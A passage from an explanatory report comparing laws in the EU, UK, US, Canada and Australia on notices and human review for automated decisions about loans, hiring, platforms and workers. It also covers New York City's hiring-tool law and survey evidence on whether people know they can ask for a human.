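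The *Data Protection Act 2018* gives people the same four safeguards against automated police decisions, but only if the decision affects them adversely. Under the UK GDPR, a decision with a legal effect is covered even if it favours the person. A lender that automatically approves a loan must therefore also give the borrower information and access to human review, although few borrowers are likely to ask for a review.

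The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The law firm Slaughter and May expects the regulator's positions to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Article 22C has been binding since February, so lenders must already comply with it, though the regulator may still change the details of the duty.

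### Information without a review under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to give some information even to people like Priya, the job applicant whose rejection counted as a human decision. Under Article 26(11), an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it is using the system. The list includes tools for recruitment, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. Software for detecting financial fraud is exempt from the credit category.

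An EU employer that uses a red, amber and green rating tool would therefore have to inform Priya as well as Tom, whom the manager rejected at a glance. But Article 26(11) itself only requires the employer to disclose the use of the system, not to reveal the rating or give reasons.

Under Article 86, people can ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt, and the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Because *Dun & Bradstreet* gives people like Tom an explanation under the GDPR, Article 86 will mostly help people like Priya,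 whose cases were decided by a human with a machine's help.

Neither article gives anyone a right to human review. The employer could tell Priya that her green rating counted for little and that the manager found her short of experience, then decline to discuss it further. The Act's separate rules on human oversight bind the organisation but don't entitle an applicant to ask for a reviewer. The lack of a review is defensible in Priya's case because a human has already made the decision. It is less defensible when an employer wrongly believes that its managers read every file, because the applicant then gets an explanation of a human judgment that nobody made.

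Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed much of the high-risk regime. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology laws, records a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 that sets fixed dates for Article 26(11). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that governments gave final approval at the end of June, and the postponement took effect in July, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). In the negotiations, the Council, which represents the member states, had proposed 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment tools and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (CADE, *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*). Employers should probably plan for the 2027 date.

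The European Commission's original proposal delayed the chapter that contains both Article 26 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, but not the chapter that contains Article 86. If the final text kept that arrangement, the right to an explanation under Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those do not apply yet. Few people are likely to get an explanation under Article 86 before the delayed chapter applies.

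### Reasons and complaints on online platforms

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 17 requires a service that stores users' content to send a user a statement of reasons if it removes their post, makes it harder to find, stops their payments or suspends their account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must arrive by the time the restriction starts, if the service has the user's electronic contact details. It must give the facts, the legal or contractual ground and the ways to challenge the decision, and disclose whether the service used automated means to find the content or make the decision.

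Article 17 covers both human and automated decisions, even those with a trivial effect on the user. Because a platform owes the user reasons either way, it lacks the incentive that an employer has under the GDPR to claim that a human was involved. Platforms must therefore send a vast number of notices, most of them about things that matter little to anyone. The notices also contain little information about automation. A user can learn that software flagged her video, but the platform need not explain how the software works or which feature of the video triggered the flag.

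Human involvement is required at the complaint stage. Under Article 20, online platforms other than small ones must run a free electronic complaints system and give users at least six months to use it. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. This does not give users a right to have a person examine the case afresh. If software drafted every answer and staff approved them, compliance would depend on how closely the staff checked. Web hosts and cloud storage companies that aren't platforms must also send the statement of reasons, but they don't have to run a complaints system, so their customers may have to go to court.

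### Platform workers

The strongest of these duties protect people who work through apps, such as drivers and food couriers. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A directive binds governments rather than companies, so a courier must rely on her own country's law, and if her government misses the deadline, she may not yet be able to use these rights against the company. Most of the directive's rules on algorithms cover the self-employed as well as employees.

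Article 9 requires the platform to tell a worker in writing, by her first day, which automated systems monitor her and which make or help to make decisions about her. The platform must describe the types of decision, the main factors and their relative importance, and the grounds on which it may suspend an account or refuse to pay. It must also give workers' representatives this information in more detail. Representatives are more likely than a new courier to read a long document about ratings, and they can compare it with what happens to their members.

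Under Article 10, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or take any other decision that does equivalent harm. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems on workers at least every two years. If these rules had been in force between 2018 and 2022, Uber's automated suspensions would have broken them however good its notices were. A platform could respond by having an employee approve a list of suspensions each morning with little scrutiny. Courts would then have to consider whether the employee was meaningfully involved, the same question the ICO faced with hiring managers.

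Article 11 then requires the platform to give written reasons for the most serious decisions, no later than the day they take effect. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the training and authority to do so, and she can ask the platform to review it. The platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it can't. These rules apply whether software made the decision or only supported it.

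Two weeks is half the basic limit that Nadia's bank has, which makes sense for someone who earns nothing while her account is closed.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

These newer laws have added duties, but the European Commission has proposed loosening the oldest one, the GDPR. In November 2025 it proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The present article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated significant decisions, except on grounds of contract, law or consent. The Commission's version would state that such decisions are allowed, but only on those three grounds.

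"Allowed only if" and "forbidden unless" mean much the same thing. The change to the contract exception has more practical effect. At present, an automated decision must be "necessary" for the contract, and a critic can object that it isn't if an employee could have made the decision. Under the new wording, a lender could rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision. According to the preamble to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a leaked draft from June, a lender with several equally effective automated methods should still choose the least intrusive one.

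Supporters argue that the law needs this clarification. An underwriter could in theory review every loan application, so on a strict reading almost no automated refusal is necessary, and the contract exception would be nearly useless for the online services it seems designed for. Lenders would then rely on consent, which means little if applicants can't get the loan without giving it. The proposal would replace only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, so people would keep the third paragraph's right to human intervention.

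EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the rewrite moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The necessity test is also the main point at which an EU lender has to justify leaving humans out before a decision takes effect. Without it, applicants would depend more on asking for a review afterwards, as they now do in Britain. But the British rules at least require the lender to tell people about the decision and how to challenge it, and the rewrite of Article 22 adds no such duty. The clarification about contracts is reasonable in itself, but the rewrite would be better if it also required lenders to mention human review in every automated refusal, which would cost them very little.

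Another part of the package could affect explanations more directly. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Nadia would make her request because she wants a loan, and a hostile bank might argue that this is not a data protection purpose. The leaked draft appears to limit the clause to cases where the organisation can demonstrate abusive intent. The package would also excuse some small businesses from sending privacy notices, but not if they make automated decisions covered by Article 22.

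According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, member states' first compromise text dropped the change to Article 22. The June draft brings the article back into the package. It seems to restore the right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its preamble still explains that a lender may automate a decision that a human could have made.

Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a failed attempt. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, though the German objections he describes were about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and the Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.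 The two sides can negotiate only after that. Until they finish, the present Article 22 and the Court's reading of it remain in force.

### Which duties include a human

| Duty | What the person gets, and when | Human review? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | General information when the organisation collects the data, or within a month if they come from elsewhere | No, information only |
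| GDPR, Article 15 | An explanation of their own decision, within a month of asking | No, information only |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | A chance to state their view and contest the decision | Yes, on request, if the decision rests on contract or consent |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information about the decision and how to challenge it; action within a month of a request | Yes, on request |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Disclosure that the organisation uses a high-risk system, probably from December 2027 | No, information only |
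| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role, on request; start date unclear | No, information only |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Reasons by the time the restriction starts | No, information only |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | A decision on a complaint, which users have at least six months to make | Partly: staff must supervise the decision |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 9 | Written information by the first working day | No, information only |
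| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | A human decision on suspending or closing an account | Yes, before the decision and without a request |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Reasons by the day a serious decision takes effect; a reply within two weeks of a request | Yes, on request |

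## What notices must say in the United States, Canada and Australia

American, Canadian and Australian laws differ in how they link notices to human review, and several do not link them at all. The United States has no general federal statute like the GDPR, but Congress has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s, and some states have begun to regulate automated decisions. New rules in California and Colorado start on 1 January 2027. Canada's federal government has rules for its own departments, while Quebec regulates private companies. Australia's new duty, which starts on 10 December 2026, covers only what a privacy policy must contain.

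### Reasons without a reviewer in US credit law

If Nadia lived in Ohio, her bank would have to send her a notice of its refusal, which Americans call an adverse action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally give the lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify her. The notice must give the specific reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, the lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that her score was too low.

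The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it and to tell the applicant that she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. An American applicant therefore learns where to look for an error without having to ask, which no article of the GDPR plainly guarantees.

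Both acts apply whether a person or a computer refused the loan, but neither gives the applicant a general right to a human decision. Nadia's dispute would go to the agency and would concern the phone debt rather than the loan. Even if the agency deleted the debt, the bank wouldn't have to reconsider her application. She would have to reapply, and the same software might decide the new application.

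The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view, in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, that a lender using complex algorithms must give specific and accurate reasons even if its model is too opaque to reveal them easily, and can't just tick the nearest reason on a sample form. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of both circulars before relying on them. Withdrawing them would not remove the duty, which comes from the statute and Regulation B, so a lender whose model can't produce specific reasons would still be breaking the regulation.

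### California's opt-out

California's new rules let some people opt out of automated decisions before they are made. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares them with Colorado's. The Californian regulations apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or make most of their money by selling or sharing personal data. They cover decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

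The regulations cover decisions that a business makes without human involvement. The test for involvement is close to the British one. A person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

The business must give people a pre-use notice by the time it collects the data it plans to process. The notice must explain which kinds of data affect the output, how the business uses the output and what part a human plays. It must also tell people that they can opt out, and how the business would decide their case if they did. Afterwards, people can ask what the output about them was and how the business used it.

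A business in California doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably prefer appeals because they should mean less work. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and refuses 3,000. Its staff would have to decide 500 cases from scratch if 5 per cent of applicants opted out, but would review only 150 if 5 per cent of those refused appealed. California could then end up with much the same arrangement as Britain, where a human becomes involved only after a refusal.

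Many job applicants won't get an opt-out or an appeal. An employer can leave out both if it uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The same exception covers admission to a course. Applicants can hardly tell whether the software works or discriminates, so in most cases the employer will judge whether the exception applies.

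### A human before the dismissal

California has a separate law for current employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and employers must comply from 1 July 2027. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision.

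The employer must give the employee a written notice when it tells her of the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name someone she can contact for more information. She can ask for a description of her own data that the system used, but the law gives her no second review, because the human review happens before the decision.

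The statement that a human corroborated the output may be worth little, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced it. For example, warehouse software might record how long each worker's scanner sits idle and recommend dismissing the slowest workers. A manager could compare a worker's idle-time score with the idle-time log, find that they match and approve the dismissal. If the scanner was broken that week, both would be wrong in the same way. The shift supervisor could have told the manager about the scanner, but the law doesn't require the manager to ask.

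*No Robo Bosses Act*, a blog post (SmarterArticles, 2026), compares the law with Amazon's 2019 defence of its productivity tracking, which was that supervisors could override the system. Amazon had dismissed roughly 300 workers for inefficiency in just over a year at its Baltimore warehouse, which had about 2,500 full-time staff. Those figures don't show how often a supervisor disagreed with the software, and the notices that SB 947 requires wouldn't either.

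The law is stronger on proof. In a case about the corroboration rules, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. This would be difficult without a record of the review. However, workers can't sue under the act themselves. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. A union contract can waive the act if it provides other protection from algorithmic management.

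An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to give workers advance notice of the systems used to make decisions about them. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it required notices from businesses using even the most innocuous tools. SB 947 requires notice only after the decision and doesn't cover hiring.

### Which Colorado law applies

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it before anyone had enforced it. The legislature had postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026 when a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

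The replacement also delays its repeal of the 2024 act until 1 January, so the old act may technically have been in force since 30 June. This probably matters little, because the state's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the old act over the summer while the new one was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the new act's start.

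The act leaves the content of the notices and much of the procedure for human review to detailed rules, which the Attorney General must adopt by 1 January. His office published a first draft on 11 August 2026 and a revised one on 6 October, and took comments until the hearing on 26 October.

### Colorado's notice after a refusal

The Colorado act applies if software "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The act can cover a decision made by a manager who reads every file, because it doesn't require the software to decide alone.

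The act has large exemptions. Insurers that follow a separate state law on algorithms count as complying with the act in their insurance business, and most of the act doesn't apply to healthcare providers and health insurers covered by the federal health privacy law. It also exempts fraud prevention, and its employment rules cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. If Uber suspended a self-employed driver in Denver on suspicion of fraud, as it did with drivers in Europe, the driver would probably fall outside the act for both reasons.

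A company must notify people before it uses the software, but a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or materially worse terms, the company must give the person a fuller notice that describes the decision and the software's part in it in plain language. This notice must also explain how to find out the software's name, its developer and the sources of its data, and how to correct errors and request a human review. Lenders can put all this in the adverse action notice that federal law already requires. In Denver, Nadia's refusal letter would therefore have to explain how to request a human review, which isn't required in Ohio.

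Under the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a reference to internal standards is too vague a reason, but "credit score and length of employment," for example, is specific enough. If the company relied on a score, it would have to disclose the score and identify the data behind it. It would also have to describe the role of any human reviewer. In one sample notice, a school tells a student that a human verified the software's decision to give her half a scholarship.

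Naming the type of data may not help much. *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's summary of graduate student Kerry Thornhill's comment on the October draft, gives the example of an employer that tells an applicant it considered "employment information". The applicant can't do anything with that. If the employer said it had recorded four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, the applicant could check the record or dispute which jobs were relevant. A notice that gave Nadia's credit score as the only reason would have the same fault, though the August draft would allow it.

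The August draft would make correction easier than review. If a company got data from someone else and has no documents to support it, the company would have to accept the person's word that the data is wrong. It would then have to rerun the decision with the corrected data if the person asked. The act doesn't let people correct a score or prediction itself, so Nadia could have the debt removed but could change her 14 per cent only through the rerun.

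### Who has to prove the software mattered

Outsiders can't see what influenced a manager, so the October draft relies on a presumption, described in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce. The rules presume that software materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the outcome was consistent with it. The company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

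The presumption gives the right result for both Priya and Tom, and no one has to measure how long their manager spent deciding. The tool rated Tom red and the manager rejected him, so the employer would have to show that the rating didn't matter. No presumption arises for Priya, because the manager rejected her despite her green rating.

The Chamber objects that the rule confuses correlation with causation. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool, so the better the tool is, the more often careful employers would have to defend themselves. The Chamber also fears that companies would see less point in having humans review decisions. The complaint is fair when a manager reads the answers of a candidate rated red and agrees with the rating. But that manager can leave a note, which would help the employer rebut the presumption.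 A rule like this would give employers such as those the ICO spoke to a reason to keep that evidence.

### Review that is "commercially reasonable"

The act defines human review strictly. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it, consider the available relevant evidence, understand the main factors behind the system's output, and not default to that output. But a company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 22C of the UK version contains that limit.

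The August draft lists factors for applying this limit, including the harm to the person, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review, and the company's size. The company must prove that a review would be unreasonable. A review is presumed reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need. In the draft's example, a landlord's software counts rental violations against a tenant, including some that an investigation had cleared her of. The software has no record of the investigation, so rerunning it wouldn't help, and the reviewer has to look at the tenant's evidence.

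Another example in the draft describes a much narrower review. A shop's software refuses a customer a store card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks only that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the limit, then confirms the refusal. That may be proportionate for a store card, but a reviewer who treated Nadia's loan the same way would find a correctly calculated score and miss the false debt. Nadia would need to dispute the debt as well as ask for human review.

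SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, asked Colorado for a broader exemption that would let businesses refuse review where it would be commercially unreasonable to reassess high-volume decisions. Its examples were rejected job applications and credit card refusals. Review could be a real burden if many people asked for it. The August draft describes an employer whose software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. If all 77 of the others asked for a review and each took 20 minutes, a reviewer would need almost 26 hours. But if one in twenty asked, there would be about four reviews, which would take less than an hour and a half. An exemption based on the number of decisions would also remove the right to review for the kinds of decision that companies have most reason to automate. It would make more sense to judge the burden by the number of requests.

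Under the August draft, the company would have to acknowledge a request within 10 days and answer it within 45. Wherever feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or one of their subordinates. The reviewer also could not use automated decision-making software in the review. The Chamber complains that the October version is still more prescriptive than the act, which the Chamber says requires only a trained person with the authority to override. But the act also requires that person to consider evidence and not to default to the output. The complaint is stronger against the draft's ban on software, because the act doesn't mention one.

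Enforcement looks limited. Only the Attorney General can act on violations, and until 2030 he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. His office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The legislature gave it $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time post.

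### Canada's impact levels and Quebec's reviewer

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board introduced in 2019, sets out in advance which cases need a human. It applies to federal departments but not companies. Before a department uses software to make or help make an administrative decision, it completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Level I is for decisions with slight, brief and reversible effects, and Level IV is for those with very serious, irreversible effects.

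At Levels I and II, the software may decide without a human's direct involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, so people with the most at stake don't have to notice a letter and reply to it to get one. Departments fill in the questionnaire about their own systems, which is a weakness because a low level saves them staff. The directive also requires notice before the decision, an explanation afterwards and information on how to challenge the result. But it refers people to existing appeal routes and doesn't create a new right to a reviewer.

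Quebec's private sector privacy law links the notice more directly to human review. Since September 2023, section 12.1 has required a company that makes a decision about someone exclusively by automated processing of their personal information to tell them so no later than when it informs them of the decision. On request, the company must tell the person what information it used, the main reasons and factors behind the decision, and that they have a right to correct the information. It must also let the person put their case to an employee who is in a position to review the decision.

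Section 12.1 covers trivial decisions as well as serious ones, which avoids arguments about what counts as "similarly significant". But the word "exclusively" leaves the same loophole as "solely" does in Europe. The section also does not require the employee to reconsider the decision. A company could let Nadia explain about the phone debt and leave the refusal unchanged, though it would then be hard to see why the law requires someone able to review it.

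### Australia's privacy policies

Australia's Parliament amended the Privacy Act in 2024 to add a duty on automated decisions, which takes effect on 10 December 2026. The duty applies if an organisation uses a computer program and personal information to make a decision that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It also applies if the program does something substantially and directly related to making that decision, so having a manager make the final decision doesn't necessarily exempt the organisation. Most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act.

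The organisation must describe in its privacy policy the kinds of personal information that such programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or contribute to. It doesn't have to tell people that a program was used in their case, give reasons or offer a review. In 2023 the government accepted a proposal to let people ask for meaningful information about how such decisions are made, but the 2024 amendments did not include it.

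### Tom's rejection in six places

Tom, whom the hiring tool rated red and the manager rejected in two seconds, shows how far these laws differ.

| Where Tom applies | What the employer must tell him | Can he reach a human? |
|---|---|---|
| US, federal law only | Nothing about its own hiring software; a copy of any background report before rejecting him because of it | No, but he can dispute errors in the report |
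| California, from January 2027 | How the software works, in advance; its output, if he asks | Probably not, because of the hiring exception |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | The decision and the software's role, within 30 days | Yes, on request, if commercially reasonable |
| A Canadian federal department | That it uses the software, in advance; an explanation afterwards | Before the decision at Levels III and IV; otherwise through existing appeals |
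| A private company in Quebec | That the decision was automated, by the time he hears of it; the main factors, if he asks | He can put his case to an employee able to review it |
| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | General information in a privacy policy | No |

The first row depends on where the employer got its information. If a background-checking company's report counted against Tom, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would require the employer to send him the report and a summary of his rights before rejecting him, so that he could point out any mistakes first. The act does not apply if the employer's own software scored the answers he typed in. Some places require narrower notices for applicants like him. New York City does so in its law on hiring tools, and Ontario requires job advertisements to disclose the use of AI in screening.

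If a Quebec court counted the manager's click as human involvement, the decision would not be exclusively automated and section 12.1 would give Tom no rights. In California, the click shouldn't count as human involvement, because the manager analysed neither the rating nor Tom's answers. The employer would have to send Tom the notice in advance, but could then rely on the hiring exception to refuse him human involvement. SB 947 wouldn't help him, since he never became an employee.

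Colorado gives Tom the clearest route to human review, but it may be too slow. The August draft would suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible", but few employers are likely to hold a job open for up to 45 days because one rejected applicant asked for a review. If a reviewer read Tom's answers and thought he deserved an interview, the job might already be filled, and he might have to wait for the next vacancy.

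## Getting notices delivered, understood and acted on

A notice can fail at any of five steps. The organisation must issue it and deliver it to the right person, who must then understand it, find something in it to contest, and ask for a review. The best evidence on the first step comes from New York City, where employers have had to notify applicants about certain hiring tools since July 2023.

### New York's missing notices

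Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools" used in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check each year how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses and tell candidates that they can ask for an alternative process. But *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, points out that the employer can refuse such a request, even one for human review, unless another law requires an alternative, for example because of a disability.

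In the study, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports (about 5 per cent) and 13 notices (about 3 per cent). In a later search, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 audit reports by early November 2024, and audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

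These figures don't measure how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight and the CV and interview 30 per cent each. The other gives the score 30 per cent and the CV and interview 35 per cent each. Only the first has to notify applicants, who can't tell the two employers apart.

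*Null Compliance* takes its title from the difficulty of knowing why an employer has posted nothing. The employer may not use an automated hiring tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have seen the audit and chosen to keep it private. It may also have emailed the notice to applicants, or posted it somewhere the students didn't look. Some employers stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

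The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool covered by the law. In one hypothetical case, 30 per cent did, so about 117 owed applicants a notice and the 13 notices mean that 11 per cent complied. In another, only 5 per cent did, so about 20 owed a notice and 65 per cent complied. The 13 notices could therefore reflect widespread evasion or a fairly good start.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits, which can help someone sue for discrimination. *Null Compliance* notes that such a case can cost far more than the law's maximum fine, which it puts at $547,500 a year. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, meaning the tool selected each group at more than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. American regulators use 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb threshold for discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or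 employers with worse results may not have published them.

### An enforcer that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to make up for that, and had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

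The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review in December 2025 that suggests one reason why. His staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. In one case the caller was instructed to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm sells help with bias audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

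The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so the check could not have caught an employer that hid its tool. The state auditors concluded that the department could investigate without a complaint but rarely did, whereas *Null Compliance* had described it as lacking that power.

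The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, and promised clearer instructions for complaints and better staff training. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because it lacked resources. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to find violations without them. Limited resources are a fair reason not to investigate every employer, but a weaker one for not checking whether complaints can get through, since the state auditors checked this by phone.

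The department may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a larger budget, more staff and a research division, and has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described "enforcement gaps" in the hiring law.

More inspectors would help, but they would still have to work out why an employer had posted nothing. The city could fix that by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses software to score applicants and, if it thinks the law doesn't apply, to explain why. Posting nothing would then be a violation in itself. The declaration would add paperwork, but most employers could finish it in an afternoon.

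### Decisions that arrive without a letter

An employer can issue a notice that few applicants see. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the work behind *Null Compliance*, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits that New York requires. In Britain, the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) reports that people in its focus groups didn't always know how employers were using automation. The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about job applicants, and all promised to act on its recommendations.

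Some decisions are hard to notice. PPC Land describes Jason, a Dutchman on a waiting list for social housing who received no invitations to view homes, although his peers did. He eventually asked for his data and learned that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first stage. Nobody had sent him a refusal, because in the housing system he counted as not yet selected.

The Dutch data protection authority, the AP, used Jason's story in a survey about algorithms. Only 36 per cent of respondents thought an algorithm had probably caused a situation like his. The figure was 39 per cent for a run of rejections from large employers and 87 per cent for targeted advertising. Doubt about the rejections can be reasonable, since a Dutch report from 2020 found that little more than one in ten employers used algorithms to select staff. But someone who doesn't suspect an algorithm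 is unlikely to make the access request that helped Jason. An organisation that filters people therefore has to treat "not selected" as a decision and tell them about it, even if its process wouldn't normally produce a letter.

### Who knows about human review, and who complains

The same survey is one of the few attempts to measure whether people know that they can ask for a human. In April 2025 the research firm Invior sent a questionnaire to 10,000 members of its citizens' panel, and 1,480 adults completed it. The AP published the results a year later. Thirty-seven per cent did not know that they had a right to human intervention. Many more knew about other rights, with 89 per cent aware that they could ask what an organisation does with their data and 81 per cent aware that they could have it corrected or deleted.

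Even the 37 per cent may be too low. The researchers asked about a right that doesn't exist, the right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37 per cent of respondents believed they had it. Some of those who seemed to know about human intervention may also have just agreed with a statement that sounded plausible.

In the same survey, 19 per cent of respondents said an organisation had made a decision against them that it couldn't explain. They mentioned job rejections, blocked accounts, fines and refused loans. Of this group, 44 per cent complained to the organisation, 5 per cent contacted the AP and 39 per cent complained to no one. The question didn't cover whether software had made the decision, so the figures describe reactions to unexplained decisions in general.

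Those who did not complain gave these reasons:

| Reason | Share of those who complained to no one |
|---|---|
| Did not know they could complain | 31% |
| Did not know where or how | 27% |
| Did not think it serious enough | 20% |
| Saw no point | 18% |

A good notice could remove the first two obstacles. If each person gave only one reason, these obstacles account for 58 per cent of the silent group, or about 23 per cent of everyone with an unexplained decision. If all of these people had complained once they knew how, the share complaining to the organisation would have risen from 44 to about 67 per cent. The actual increase would have been smaller, because some would have found another reason not to complain. People who see no point in complaining need evidence that reviewers sometimes change their minds, which instructions don't provide.

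The figures for these reasons are based on only about 110 people (39 per cent of 19 per cent of 1,480), so chance alone could put the 31 per cent figure off by nine points either way.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. Only 15 per cent of the panel members answered, and the stated margin of error of 2.5 points doesn't allow for differences between them and everyone else. Invior weighted the answers by age and gender, but that can't correct for having too few people who struggle with Dutch or avoid online forms. People who join a citizens' panel and then answer questions about algorithms are probably better informed than average and more willing to complain, so the true level of awareness and the true share who complain are both likely to be lower. The 19 per cent could be wrong in the other direction, because people with a grievance have more reason to fill in the questionnaire.

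### Experiments on wording, reasons and timing

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether a better notice would have changed what people did. But experiments on automated decisions have mostly measured what people understood or felt.

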